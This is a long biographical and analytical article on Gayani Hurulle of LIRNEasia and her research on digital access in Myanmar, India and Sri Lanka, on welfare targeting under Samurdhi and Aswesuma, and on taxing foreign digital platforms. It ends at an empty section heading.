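# Gayani Hurulle: a career in digital policy research at LIRNEasia

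## Education, posts and colleagues

Gayani Hurulle is a Senior Research Manager at LIRNEasia, a non-profit think tank in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that researches digital and infrastructure policy across Asia. She still held that title in October 2026, when Ameresekere reported on a session she had moderated the month before (*LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Gayani Hurulle at the Internet Governance Forum*, 2026). Much of her early work concerned access to phones and the internet in Myanmar. She has since studied poverty and welfare payments, the taxation of foreign technology companies and, most recently, ways of estimating how much of people's work AI could affect. Ekanayake summarised a talk on this last subject in *Measuring AI exposure in the labour market* (2026). LIRNEasia does most of its research in teams, and Hurulle often presents results that a larger group produced.

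### LIRNEasia

LIRNEasia (short for Learning Initiatives on Reforms for Network Economies Asia) opened in 2004 with an executive director and two full-time staff, in a 15-by-20-foot office at the back of a training institute's parking lot. According to its *People Archive*, fifteen staff now work from the Colombo office, some of them part-time, and more than 30 outside researchers and consultants work from other countries and cities. It is a non-profit under the Sri Lanka Companies Act, with board members from the private and non-profit sectors, according to its *Board Archive*.

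LIRNEasia studies information and communication technology (ICT), meaning phones, computers, the internet and the services that run on them, and the laws and regulators that determine who can use them and at what price. *Policy Influence in Crisis*, an October 2023 article by Galpaya, Hurulle and Gunawardana, reports that LIRNEasia objected from the start to exporting rules from rich countries with well-funded regulators to Asian agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff.

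LIRNEasia describes itself as "pro-poor, pro-market". In its *What we do*, the phrase means support for decentralised innovation, including through competitive markets, on condition that the poor benefit. At the time of one of its older campaigns, for example, many countries were pushing for number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they change operator. LIRNEasia's research showed that the poorest users cared more about low prices. They had already got round the cost of calling other networks by owning several SIM cards and leaving missed calls as signals. So LIRNEasia urged governments to license more operators before turning to portability.

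Grants pay for most of the projects, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which supports research in developing countries, has been a recurring funder throughout Hurulle's career. LIRNEasia (2010) named IDRC and Britain's Department for International Development as its primary funders at the time. Both also supported the study of free mobile data in Myanmar that Hurulle later presented abroad, and LIRNEasia (2017) listed the software organisation Mozilla and the Google Policy Fellowship programme as further backers. A competitive IDRC grant covered most of the Covid-19 research and the start of the welfare research. FutureWORKS, the research initiative on the future of work whose Asian hub hosted Hurulle's AI talk, is also an IDRC initiative, according to LIRNEasia's *Research Team Archives*.

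### How the surveys work and how they reach governments

LIRNEasia relies heavily on nationally representative surveys, which let researchers project results from a sample to a country's whole population. Researchers typically select places and then households at random, and weight the answers so that no region or group counts for more than its share. The survey behind Hurulle's poverty work had a sample of 10,000.

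A survey of this kind can show how many households own a smartphone, but it is poor at showing why the others do not. Mixed-methods research, which LIRNEasia gives as Hurulle's speciality, therefore combines surveys and statistics with interviews or group discussions. Researchers speak to few people this way and usually pick them for their circumstances, so the answers cannot be generalised to a whole country. But participants can explain things that a questionnaire would miss, and researchers can change the questions as they go. LIRNEasia paired its 10,000-person survey with interviews and group discussions across 12 districts. When the government changed where people collected their welfare payments, the team added questions about the change to fieldwork already under way and took the answers to officials before the study ended.

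Galpaya and colleagues describe how LIRNEasia usually gets its findings to governments. It presents directly to officials where it can, sends policy briefs, and repeats the evidence at national and international meetings. Its staff write newspaper articles and appear on television. It often hires public relations firms to bring journalists to its press conferences, and it puts nearly all its data online after removing details that identify respondents. LIRNEasia also showed its 2006 and 2008 household surveys to telephone companies before anyone else, so that they could design cheaper services for poor customers. In annual staff reviews, it rewards researchers who use their work to build a public profile, which may help explain why Hurulle appears on so many panels.

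Posts by Hurulle trace one survey along this path. In December 2016 LIRNEasia's chief executive and the founders of MIDO, a partner organisation in Myanmar, took the results of that year's national ICT survey to the country's deputy minister of transport and communications. Two months later a deputy director general in the telecommunications department quoted the figures at a workshop on universal service, the policy of extending phone and internet service to people whom commercial providers do not reach. The Universal Service Strategy document of January 2018 then quoted the survey extensively. Think tanks rarely get firmer evidence that a government has read their work, but this does not show whether the policy would have been different without the survey.

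LIRNEasia was lucky with the timing of its 2021 survey in Sri Lanka. The survey was about the pandemic's effects on schooling, food and work, and had only a handful of questions on government payments. When the economy collapsed in 2022, reform of cash payments to the poor became urgent, and nobody else had recent figures on who was receiving them. LIRNEasia's chief executive presented the data to the visiting International Monetary Fund delegation. Hurulle gave the opening presentation on a panel that several members of parliament attended and discussed the research in a 45-minute television interview. Her newspaper article on the delivery of benefits reached the newly appointed Welfare Benefits Board.

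LIRNEasia's reputation for digital policy was a disadvantage in this work. Officials saw the pandemic as a matter for health experts, and others working on welfare reform were used to more traditional ways of collecting data. LIRNEasia had to rely on the credibility of partners, including the Advocata Institute, a Colombo think tank on public finance, and the Education Forum, which regularly brings education officials and teachers together.

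During the school closures, LIRNEasia argued for lessons by television, radio and post as well as online, and many children did get some teaching offline. But Galpaya and colleagues write that they "cannot draw causal links" between their advocacy and what the government and schools did. Their broader conclusion, that LIRNEasia's work has contributed to change, needs at least as much caution, because all three had worked at LIRNEasia and wrote for a programme supported by IDRC, which also funded the research.

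### Education and career

Hurulle has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of London and a master's in public policy from the National University of Singapore, according to LIRNEasia. The master's appears to date from 2020, since the university's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy listed her that June as "MPP 2020" and as secretary of its Sri Lankan alumni chapter for 2020 to 2022 (LKYSPP, 2020). The date of her bachelor's degree is not on public record.

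By 2020 she had been writing for LIRNEasia's website for about six years. The earliest post under her name, LIRNEasia's *2014 Disaster Risk Reduction Public Lecture* (2014), describes a lecture on tsunami warnings on 19 June 2014. The next, LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), discusses a research paper on whether written business laws reflect how an economy functions. In April 2016 Hurulle wrote up an event in Yangon on gender and mobile phones, and most of her posts over the next two years concern Myanmar. The first three posts don't give her a job title or show when LIRNEasia hired her.

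There is also no public account of how Hurulle, an economics graduate, came to digital policy. Her interviews with the magazine Echelon and the broadcaster Yarl TV, both in LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle Archives*, are about the state of Sri Lanka's digital economy.

In 2017 she attended the Annenberg-Oxford Media Policy Institute, a course at the University of Oxford, with funding from the Ford Foundation. She described it in LIRNEasia's *Experiences at the Annenberg-Oxford Media Policy Institute* (2017). The course covered the architecture of the internet, net neutrality (the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike) and multistakeholderism (the idea that governments, companies and civil society should govern the internet together). Participants also debated where free expression ends and hate speech begins, a discussion she expected to be useful for LIRNEasia's upcoming research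 on online behaviour in Myanmar.

Hurulle presented LIRNEasia's studies of free and subsidised data in Myanmar and India at the course. Part of her talk dealt with zero-rating, which lets customers use a particular app or site without the data counting towards their bill or allowance. Its defenders hope that it brings new people online. The researchers had met nobody in Myanmar who had started using the internet because of it, but Hurulle noted in a blog post that this might be because they had not recruited respondents at random.

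LIRNEasia posted Hurulle's staff profile on 12 March 2018. That August, she and her colleagues launched a report in Yangon on ICT and disability in Myanmar, with Hurulle as first author. She returned to Yangon to present research in January 2019 and attended the Myanmar Digital Rights Forum for the third time in February 2020, so she seems to have kept up her LIRNEasia work while studying for the master's.

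The earliest dated use of the title Senior Research Manager is in Daily FT's *Access to education during first lockdown high, but not without problems* (2021), a newspaper report of 9 December 2021 on the launch of a LIRNEasia survey, where she was a panellist. Any earlier title is missing from the public record. From 2022 onwards posts by Hurulle and by colleagues allow a fuller list of her public roles. The main dated ones are these:

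| Date | Occasion | Hurulle's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2022 | International Communication Association conference, South Asia hub: health communication during Covid-19 | Panellist | Hurulle |
| 23 June 2022 | United Nations workshop for officials from over 15 Asia-Pacific countries: universal service funds | Speaker, with Rohan Samarajiva | Hurulle |
| 5 August 2022 | Advocata Institute conference on economic reform: welfare payments | Presenter | Hurulle |
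| 4 January 2024 | Committee on social protection for workers, at the labour ministry's invitation | Presenter, with Samarajiva and Tharaka Amarasinghe | Hurulle |
| August 2024 | Sri Lankan chartered accountants' tax symposium | Panellist | LIRNEasia |
| By June 2026 | FutureWORKS Asia session on measuring AI exposure | Presenter | Ekanayake |
| 23 September 2026 | Internet Governance Forum Sri Lanka: the digital economy | Moderator | Ameresekere |

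At the September 2026 forum, she put questions to the top civil servant in Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy, two company heads and a regional manager of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names.

She has also worked as a consultant. An older version of her official biography, LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle*, lists the World Bank as a current client, with work in its digital development practice and its social protection and labour practice. The current version lists the World Bank as a former client and the Asian Development Bank as a current one. Both list Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Infrastructure and Information Technology and the professional services firm EY as former clients. Neither version dates the consultancies or describes what she delivered.

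The current biography also adds the Maldives and Nepal to the countries she has worked on. It adds two subjects, cross-border data flows and social insurance for informal workers, including those who find jobs through online platforms. Both versions name her as the leader of LIRNEasia's work on poverty and social protection, the public programmes, such as cash transfers and contributory insurance, that guard people against poverty and loss of income. The field was new to both her and LIRNEasia, which had not studied it in detail before the crisis of 2022. Neither biography mentions AI, although she was presenting on it by mid-2026.

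### Colleagues

Helani Galpaya, LIRNEasia's chief executive, wrote the Myanmar disability report and the article on policy influence with Hurulle. Before joining LIRNEasia, she worked at Sri Lanka's government ICT agency and, earlier, in consulting and banking in the United States, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Galpaya, Helani*. She has a master's degree in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

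Rohan Samarajiva is LIRNEasia's founding chair and was also its chief executive for the first eight years. Before that, he was Sri Lanka's director general of telecommunications in 1998 and 1999, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Rohan Samarajiva*. Galpaya and colleagues credit him with opening many of the conversations with policymakers on welfare reform.

Dilshan Fernando, the second author of the disability report, is now a Research Fellow at LIRNEasia. Tharaka Amarasinghe was already a Research Manager when Galpaya, Zainudeen and Amarasinghe (2018) was published in November 2018, and joined Hurulle and Samarajiva at the labour ministry committee in 2024. Shenali Bamaramannage is a former LIRNEasia researcher who worked on technology, economic growth and sustainability. Like Hurulle, she has an economics degree from the University of London and a connection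 to Advocata, where she worked in the research and communications teams.

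## Internet access, disability and digital skills

In studying digital access, Hurulle and her colleagues have measured whether people can get online, what they do there, and which tasks they can manage without help. In LIRNEasia's 2021 survey of Sri Lanka, 61% of households had an active internet connection, but only 44% of people aged 15 and over had ever used the internet, according to the Daily Mirror, a Colombo newspaper. Hurulle said in Echelon's 2024 interview *Navigating Inequality* that just 31% could post information online without help.

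### Phones and free data in Myanmar

LIRNEasia surveyed Myanmar while mobile phones were spreading rapidly. Hurulle reported that mobile ownership in rural areas rose from 26% to 53% between 2015 and 2016. By the 2016 survey, 83% of households nationwide had a mobile phone, but digital skills were still poor. The government drew on the survey for the proposals on affordability, device ownership and digital skills in its Universal Service Strategy.

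Governments often pay for such plans from a universal service fund, to which phone companies typically contribute a share of their revenue. Hurulle and Samarajiva gave a United Nations talk on these funds in 2022. The money has traditionally been used to build masts and lay cables, which does little for people who can't afford a smartphone or don't know how to use one. By the mid-2010s, a lack of coverage explained only part of why people were offline. Peter Cihon, who studied free mobile data in Myanmar with Galpaya, noted that 70% of the world's population lived within reach of a data signal but only 45% was online.

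Zero-rating was one commercial response to the cost of data. Most internet users in developing countries buy data in small, metered amounts, so free use of even one app saves them money. Supporters also see it as a way to get people online. Opponents consider it a breach of net neutrality and fear that poor users will never leave the "walled garden" of free content and will come to think that Facebook is the internet.

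The dispute centred on Free Basics, Facebook's package of free apps, which the former state monopoly MPT offered in Myanmar. India's telecommunications regulator ended Free Basics there in 2016 by banning discriminatory data tariffs. Galpaya, who led LIRNEasia's work on the issue, thought opponents had ignored the evidence. In posts gathered in LIRNEasia's *zero rating Archives*, she pointed out that poor people were using the text-only version of Facebook as a cheap substitute for calls and text messages. LIRNEasia did not defend every kind of zero-rating. It saw less harm in an offer that covered all music services, for example, than in one that favoured a single company's app.

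LIRNEasia's studies in Myanmar and India were part of a Mozilla-funded project in seven countries. In July 2016 the researchers held group discussions in Yangon Region with 63 people who already used mobile internet, most of them in urban areas. They also interviewed street vendors and companies. As Cihon reported, respondents neither knew of nor used anything on Free Basics apart from Facebook. But LIRNEasia's *Myanmar's walled garden has holes, big ones* (2017) reported that most active users of free content also used Google, news sites and other apps, and described following links out of Facebook. Urban respondents were more likely to leave the free content.

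These findings complicated the arguments on both sides. Free Basics was supposed to offer a small selection of the internet, but in practice people treated it as free Facebook. However, they were not confined to the services it offered. There was some support for the fear that users would confuse Facebook with the internet. Cihon said in an interview that some customers of Telenor's free service did not distinguish between the two. Galpaya replied that in Myanmar Facebook was the internet "whether it's free or not". The sample included only existing users, so it cannot show how common any of this was.

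In India, the researchers spoke to people from low- and middle-income households in the New Delhi area about the offers companies had devised to get round the ban. Hurulle presented both studies, but Galpaya and Cihon gave interviews as the Myanmar study's researchers.

LIRNEasia's next study in Myanmar was about what people encountered online. LIRNEasia, MIDO and the market research company Kantar TNS were interviewing 95 people in Yangon, Mandalay and Myitkyina in late August 2017 when the conflict in Rakhine State escalated. Many respondents brought up the fighting. Hurulle wrote that a few said posts they had seen online made them want to incite violence. The writers' organisation PEN Myanmar had already found that hate speech on Facebook tended to follow political events.

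The interviews are disturbing but limited evidence. They record what a few people said they felt during an exceptional week, and do not measure how often such feelings led to violence. They are relevant to zero-rating because critics had linked free Facebook to hate speech. LIRNEasia replied that the full version of Facebook, with its pictures and video, was the bigger channel for hate speech.

All these findings predate the military coup of February 2021. That December, the military ordered phone companies to double their data prices, and some poorer people have since stopped using the internet. The growth in 2015 and 2016 therefore does not indicate how much access people in Myanmar have today.

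### The disability study

The 2018 report on disability came out of questions from the audience at LIRNEasia's courses in Myanmar. When the team presented its general findings on ICT, disabled people's organisations and members of parliament asked about disabled users. Hurulle describes this in *Research on ICTs for Persons with Disabilities in Myanmar Launched* (2018), a post of hers reprinted by G3ict, an organisation that promotes accessible technology.

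In *Enabling the Disabled* (2018), Hurulle, Fernando and Galpaya examined how disabled people used ICT, what prevented them from using it, and how far it could help with education, transport and earning a living. The fieldwork took place in May 2018 in Yangon, Mandalay, Shan State and Ayeyarwady. The 101 respondents had visual, hearing or physical disabilities. The team held group discussions and in-depth interviews, and also interviewed people with special knowledge of the subject.

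Respondents complained of inaccessible public transport and study materials, and of unequal opportunities at work. Many of the barriers they described had little to do with phones, and technology can only partly make up for them. For instance, a phone can read a textbook aloud only if someone has supplied the text in digital form.

Myanmar's disability rights law already covered many of the complaints, but little had happened since, in many cases because implementation, the responsibility of a national committee, had stalled. The committee was formed only between the fieldwork and the report's launch. Hurulle presented the findings at the launch, which about 50 people attended, and a member of Yangon's regional parliament brought legal documents into the panel discussion.

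The team proposed policy changes and practical measures, emphasizing what disabled people could do with the smartphones then spreading through Myanmar. According to LIRNEasia, the team took them to 23 members of the national parliament, and to regional members and the local media. LIRNEasia now dates its first disability study in Myanmar to 2015, although Hurulle described the 2018 project as its first systematic work on the subject.

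The study could not show how many disabled people in Myanmar owned a phone, or whether they were less likely than other people to be online. Its sample also did not include people with intellectual disabilities. In Nepal, LIRNEasia followed its interviews with a nationally representative survey that counted people by type of disability and measured the barriers they faced. It also ran a hackathon there that produced two apps for people with speech or hearing disabilities.

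### The pandemic surveys

LIRNEasia's 2021 pandemic survey in Sri Lanka covered 2,500 households in 125 of the country's smallest administrative divisions. LIRNEasia carried out a counterpart survey in India with ICRIER, an economic policy institute in New Delhi, and Hurulle was on the project team. Interviewers visited 7,000 Indian households between March and August 2021, in every part of the country except Kerala, where Covid-19 made fieldwork impossible.

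The Indian figures below come from LIRNEasia and ICRIER's *Access to services during COVID-19 in "Digital India"* (2021). The Sri Lankan figures come from the Daily Mirror and from LIRNEasia's *Access to education during the first lockdown was high* (2021).

| Measure | India | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 and over who had ever used the internet | 47% | 44% |
| Households with an internet connection | 62% | 61% |
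| Households with enrolled children that had a connection | 64% | 76% (in 2020) |
| Enrolled children who received any teaching during school closures | 20% | 85% (March to July 2020) |
| Connected families that received such teaching | 31% of households | 90% of children |

LIRNEasia's *Digital connectivity more than doubles during COVID shutdowns in India* (2021) gives another figure for India's rate of internet use, 49%. That figure leaves out people over 65, who are less likely to be online.

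Only 19% of people in India had used the internet in 2017, and about 132 million came online in 2020 and 2021. Of the 81 million who did so in 2020, 43% gave the pandemic as a reason. Between 2017 and 2021, internet use rose from 26% to 57% among men and from 11% to 36% among women. The gender gap grew from 15 to 21 percentage points, but it fell from 57% to 37% by LIRNEasia's measure, which divides the difference between men's and women's rates by the men's rate.

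Internet use in Sri Lanka grew more slowly, from 37% in 2018. Its gender gap shrank from 34% to 7%, the Daily Mirror reported, but rural residents were still 19% less likely to be online than urban ones. Daily FT's *Internet use in SL has grown due to pandemic* (2021) reported that India had overtaken Sri Lanka despite having a lower income per head. The surveys don't quite establish that India was ahead, because its three-point lead is within their combined margin of error. Nigeria, another poorer country, was clearly ahead at 54%. At the launch of the Sri Lankan survey, Hurulle called for affordable, high-quality internet for everyone and for better digital skills.

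The largest difference between the two countries was in schooling, and internet access explains little of it. About six in ten households in each country were online, but more than two thirds of connected Indian families with enrolled children received no remote teaching. Sujata Gamage of the Education Forum credited Sri Lanka's teachers and local officials, who sent work by WhatsApp or left it at the school gate for collection. Parents had also rushed to get connected. Only 34% of Sri Lankan households with enrolled children had internet access in 2018. The two school figures don't cover exactly the same period, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 65 percentage points.

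Sri Lanka's 85% is generous because it includes any teaching, even notes on paper. When Hurulle presented the data to the Education Forum in March 2022, she said that 63% of primary and secondary students had access to online education, including those who only received notes through a WhatsApp group. Half of enrolled children had live online lessons, and 48% got feedback on their work. Students about to sit the Advanced Level or Scholarship examinations were the most likely to have studied online. More than 58% of households were dissatisfied with remote education.

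Few children in India received any teaching, but 55% of those who did had live lessons, and the same share got feedback. In 38% of Indian households with enrolled children, at least one child had dropped out of school because of Covid-19.

### Digital skills

Having used the internet once requires little skill, so LIRNEasia also asked Sri Lankans in 2021 about particular tasks. Hurulle told Echelon that 31% could post information online and 29% could search for information and install apps without help. Since 44% had ever been online, this suggests that around three in ten internet users needed help with these basic tasks.

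The pandemic forced some people to learn quickly. Hurulle gave the example of mothers who had to learn unfamiliar software so that their children could attend lessons. Among the economically active population, 18% had to learn new skills. More than half of this group had to learn to find basic information online, 38% to create a user account and 32% to enter and process simple data.

The Indian survey is another reason to expect skills to matter more as access spreads. In 2017, 82% of Indians who did not use the internet said the main reason was that they didn't know what it was. By 2021 this had fallen to 49%, while the share who said they didn't know how to use it had risen from 3% to 18%. Publicity and cheaper data may be enough to reach the first group, but the second probably needs teaching.

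Hurulle is the fourth of six authors on a chapter about whether gender in itself affects a person's chances of being online and having digital skills, based on the 2021 data. According to LIRNEasia (2025), they conclude that women in India and Sri Lanka still lag behind men in mobile use, internet use and skills. The data were four years old by the time the chapter appeared in a report by EQUALS (2025), a partnership on gender and technology whose founders include the UN's telecommunications agency. In June 2025, Hurulle was still presenting the 2021 data, along with the 2017 and 2018 surveys, to officials at a workshop in Bangkok, according to LIRNEasia's *Digital skills Archives*.

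In the first half of 2025, 60.4% of people in Sri Lanka aged 5 to 69 had used the internet in the previous twelve months, up from 51.2% two years earlier, according to the Department of Census and Statistics' *Computer Literacy Statistics 2025* (2025). Comparing this with LIRNEasia's earlier figure of 44% would exaggerate the growth since then, because the official survey leaves out people over 69, few of whom are likely to be online. The gap between the sexes is now small, with 62.4% of men and boys using the internet and 58.6% of women and girls. Age makes a much bigger difference, with 90.3% of people aged 20 to 24 using the internet compared with 21.5% of those in their sixties. On the tea and rubber estates, 45.6% of people used the internet.

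The same bulletin puts digital literacy at 70.8%, but its definition is much less demanding than LIRNEasia's skills questions. It counts anyone who can use a computer, tablet or smartphone on their own as digitally literate, so the rate can exceed the share of people who use the internet. Computer literacy, the ability to use a computer on one's own, stood at 38.4%. A five-year-old who can play a computer game counts as computer literate. LIRNEasia had long criticised the official definition of computer literacy as outdated, and Samarajiva jointly headed a committee that worked on a better definition of digital literacy, according to LIRNEasia's *computer-literate Archives*.

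The gap between the two rates reflects how Sri Lankans get online. Smartphones made up about 80% of the devices people used for the internet or email, and only 21.4% of households owned a desktop or laptop. Daily FT's *Digital divide persists despite rising literacy* (2026) noted that formal jobs, education and public administration typically require computer skills.

A draft National Digital Policy had proposed that 70% of Sri Lankans should be using the internet by 2025, but the official rate early that year was almost ten percentage points lower. Leaving young children out of the count would raise the rate only slightly. According to LIRNEasia, the target came from a forecast that extended the trend from 2000 to 2017 and put the highest achievable rate at 74%.

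## Poverty, welfare payments and taxes on digital companies

Since 2022, much of Hurulle's work has been about which families in Sri Lanka should get welfare payments and how the government can tax foreign technology companies that earn money in the country without an office there. After the economic collapse that year, LIRNEasia made poverty and welfare the main subject of its next national survey.

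### The 2022–23 poverty survey

LIRNEasia's *Social Safety Nets and the State of Poverty in Sri Lanka* (2023) reported that 31% of the population, or 7 million people, lived below the national poverty line, based on visits to 10,062 households between 20 August 2022 and 10 March 2023. The government's survey had found 14.3%, or 3 million people, below the line in 2019. Between the two surveys, the poverty line almost doubled, from Rs 6,966 to Rs 13,777 per person per month, because prices rose so fast.

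Poverty tripled in urban areas, from 6% to 18%, but it was still far higher on the estates, at 51%. In January 2024 Hurulle and two colleagues told the labour ministry's committee that 28% of workers were poor, only three percentage points below the rate for the whole population.

The figure of 4 million newly poor people compares surveys by two different organisations, so differences in how they measured spending may explain some of the increase, but probably not much of it. In the week before the interview, 47% of households had cut their portions at mealtimes. Half had spent savings in the previous month to meet daily needs, and 32% had sold household assets. But Hurulle, Bamaramannage and Galpaya (2023) report in *Data for Poverty Measurement* that inequality fell as the best-off households' share of total spending shrank.

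The 31% figure is for the worst of the crisis and is too old to use as the current rate. The economy has been recovering since 2024, but in June 2026 the French treasury (DG Trésor) still described poverty and inequality as high in its country note, *Sri Lanka : un modèle social sous contrainte*.

### Two ways of identifying the poor

At the time of the survey, Sri Lanka's main cash transfer was Samurdhi, which paid 1.7 million families. Only 40% of them were poor. Samurdhi reached 31% of the poorest tenth of households and 4% of the richest tenth. Eligibility depended partly on income, which officials could rarely verify, so they had a lot of discretion. One man in Polonnaruwa told LIRNEasia's interviewers that he got onto the list only after he started going to the ruling party's election meetings. Recipients had been on the programme for over ten years on average, so few places opened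 up.

Aswesuma, which replaced Samurdhi in 2023, was meant to rely less on officials' judgement. Families apply, and an enumerator visits to collect data on 22 indicators covering education, health, income and spending, assets, housing and family make-up. A formula turns the answers into a deprivation score, which determines whether the family qualifies and how much it receives. Under the 2023 plan, 400,000 "severely poor" families would get Rs 15,000 a month, little more than the poverty line for one person. Families in the mildest category would get Rs 2,500.

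The score and the poverty line can lead to opposite conclusions about the same family. In a simplified example with two invented families of four, every indicator counts equally and a family needs eight deprivations to qualify.

| | The Pereras | The Silvas |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Own a brick house with a toilet and electricity; the father's building work has dried up | Rent a small house with an earth floor and no toilet; little schooling, one parent chronically ill; a relative abroad sends money |
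| Monthly spending per person | Rs 11,000 | Rs 16,000 |
| Below the poverty line of Rs 13,777? | Yes | No |
| Deprivations out of 22 | 2 | 10 |
| Qualify under the score? | No | Yes |

In *Relationship between monetary poverty and multidimensional social assistance eligibility criteria*, a draft that LIRNEasia published for comment in August 2023, Hurulle, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the national survey to see how closely the two measures agree. They found a weak to moderate positive relationship. More deprived families tend to be poorer in money terms, but families like the Pereras and the Silvas are common. The match is surprisingly loose, since income and spending are among the 22 indicators.

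The government planned to pay 2 million families, about the number below the poverty line. In its survey presentation, LIRNEasia calculated a score for each household surveyed and identified the 2 million families that the formula would rank as most in need. These included just 53% of poor families. The other 47%, about 940,000 families, would miss out, while a similar number above the line would be paid.

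A lottery that picked 2 million of Sri Lanka's 6.9 million families would have reached 29% of the poor, so the formula is much better than chance. It also does better than Samurdhi, which reached 32% of poor families with slightly fewer places. The real programme could reach fewer poor families than the formula would, because some never registered. Some estate residents, for instance, had heard that estate employees were not eligible.

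Calling the 940,000 an error assumes that spending is the right test of need. Hurulle and colleagues argue in their paper on measurement that a government should first decide which kind of poverty it wants to relieve. Spending tends to be steadier than income, and Sri Lanka's poverty line has a clear basis in the cost of 2,030 calories a day, although the government has not disclosed exactly what else it includes. A spending measure would also identify the Pereras as poor as soon as they cut back on food. The main drawback is that detailed spending surveys cover only a sample, so they can show which groups are poor but not which families to pay.

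Deprivation scores draw heavily on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who thought of poverty as a lack of things people are able to do and be, such as being healthy or educated. On this view the Silvas are poor even in a month when the money from abroad arrives. Comparing countries is difficult because there is no agreed list of these capabilities. But an enumerator can see a floor or a roof, while there is little record of a day labourer's income.

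A score built largely on housing, schooling and assets seems better suited to long-term poverty than to a sudden crisis, because a house does not change when its owner loses a job. The think tank Verité Research also considers such indexes good for measuring poverty but typically less suitable for deciding who gets benefits. LIRNEasia urged the government to reconsider its definitions to include the newly poor. The government also relies on out-of-date information when it first divides the money among districts, using their share of monetary poverty in 2019, before the crisis.

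The new system was controversial from the start. *An Empirical Assessment on Appropriateness of Alternative Poverty Measurements* (2023), which cites the draft by Hurulle and her co-authors, describes public anger that Aswesuma had left out many people seen as poor. Critics also said that applicants could manipulate the criteria, and inexperienced enumerators made mistakes entering data.

### Delivering the payments

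On 29 August 2022, the head of the Samurdhi department ordered that allowances for older people, disabled people and kidney patients also be paid through Samurdhi banks. Recipients had previously collected them from post offices, state banks and local government offices. Hurulle criticised the change in the Daily FT newspaper.

The survey later provided good evidence for her side. Samurdhi recipients spent an average of four hours collecting a payment, including two and a half hours waiting at the bank. The median was 2 hours and 18 minutes, so some very long trips raised the average. People complained that officers were often absent. One person in Colombo described different staff using many ledgers to check whether someone had taken out a loan, repaid it or fallen behind. These problems made it hard to defend moving sick and elderly people into the same queues.

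Hurulle argued on television for using bank accounts and mobile technology instead. There were about 1,050 Samurdhi banks, compared with over 4,000 branches of regulated banks. Of adults living in poverty, 60% had an account at a regulated bank, or 71% including Samurdhi banks. The other 29% would need to open an account to be paid this way. The government's 2022 design for Aswesuma already included payment into bank accounts, so the research supported this policy but did not originate it.

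Registration for welfare payments was still on paper, and some officials had collected forms and then failed to process them. Since 92% of poor households had a mobile phone but only 32% of poor adults had ever used the internet, LIRNEasia proposed registration by text message as well as online. South Africa had used text messages for its pandemic benefits.

LIRNEasia also wanted the government to check applicants' answers against other official records. An enumerator described asking a family about a vehicle outside their house. They said it belonged to a neighbour who had no room to park, but a village official later confirmed that it was theirs. A link to the vehicle register might have settled the question immediately, though no register would show what a street vendor or day labourer earns. The Integrated Welfare Management System, the government's main platform for managing welfare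 payments, would need such links. At Sri Lanka's National Social Protection Dialogue, LIRNEasia and the World Bank convened a session on improving the system.

### The welfare budget

In LIRNEasia's *Cents and sensibility* (2025), a commentary on the 2026 budget, Hurulle looked beyond welfare payments to social protection spending as a whole, for which the government had set aside Rs 837 billion, or 9.3% of the budget. Public-sector pensions and related payments take up 68% of this. Hurulle puts Aswesuma's payments to families at just 1% of the budget, but her other figures suggest a somewhat higher share. She says a Rs 4.2 billion programme to help recipients into work costs less than 3% of the value of the cash transfers, which would make the transfers worth at least Rs 140 billion, or nearly 1.6% of the budget. Pensions and related payments would still cost about four times as much as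 the transfers.

Most public servants do not contribute to their pensions. Hurulle proposes that new recruits should, with the state paying the rest. The government introduced such a scheme in 2003 and revoked it in 2006. She accepts that making existing staff contribute would be very unpopular and that a reform limited to recruits might take decades to affect the public finances. Her proposal is a sensible answer to the cost of an ageing population, but it would not free any money for poor families soon.

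In the shorter term, she wants the government to find out what has happened to Aswesuma recipients' jobs and working hours since payments began, although research from around the world does not show that cash transfers necessarily discourage work. The government could then compare the transfers with its employment schemes and fund whatever works. She also wants ministries to coordinate better. In mid-2024 the cabinet approved a policy that called for a national social protection committee, but nobody appointed one. A new strategy for 2025 to 2035 proposes one again.

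The Morning, a Colombo newspaper, reported that Aswesuma reaches 1.8 million families. If there were still as many poor families as in 2022–23, about 200,000 of them would get no payment even with perfect targeting.

### Why tax law misses foreign platforms

Countries have traditionally taxed a foreign company's profits only if it has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. A platform can sell advertising, films or taxi bookings to people in Sri Lanka without having either. Hurulle (2023), in *Digital economy & taxation in South and Southeast Asia*, pointed out how much money might be going untaxed as a result. Revenue in Asia and the Pacific for Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose from $21 billion in 2018 to $47 billion in 2022.

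There are two separate gaps, one in direct taxes on the company's profits and the other in value-added tax (VAT), an indirect tax that the seller adds to the customer's bill. In the Daily Mirror's *Bridging the digital tax divide* (2024), Hurulle and Shenali Bamaramannage wrote mainly about VAT. Their example is Dilan, a commuter who can book a ride through a foreign company or a local one, which has to pay more tax.

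They give no figures, but the difference can be worked out from Sri Lanka's VAT rate of 18%. Suppose each company needs Rs 1,000 for a trip and the tax applies to the whole fare. The local company has to charge Rs 1,180. Its foreign rival can charge Rs 1,100, which saves Dilan Rs 80 and earns the rival Rs 100 more than it needs. If the local company cuts its price to Rs 1,000, it keeps only Rs 847 after tax. If VAT applies only to the platform's commission, the advantage shrinks to Rs 36 on a commission of Rs 200.

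Fair competition is a stronger argument for the tax than revenue. In June 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that VAT on digital services could raise 0.04% to 0.08% of GDP, or roughly $30 million to $60 million a year. Hurulle and Bamaramannage doubted the estimate because the IMF neither explained its method nor defined digital services. Even if the estimate is right, the tax would cover only about 6% to 13% of the minimum that Sri Lanka's IMF programme requires the country to spend on social safety nets, which is 0.6% to 0.7% of GDP.

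The other objection is that Dilan may end up paying the tax instead of the foreign company. Hurulle and Bamaramannage acknowledged that companies would probably pass it on to customers. If customers then used the services much less, the government would collect less than expected. Indirect taxes already made up 70% of Sri Lanka's tax revenue in 2022. Hurulle and Bamaramannage recommended considering a lower VAT rate and also looking at direct taxes.

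### The debate on Amount A

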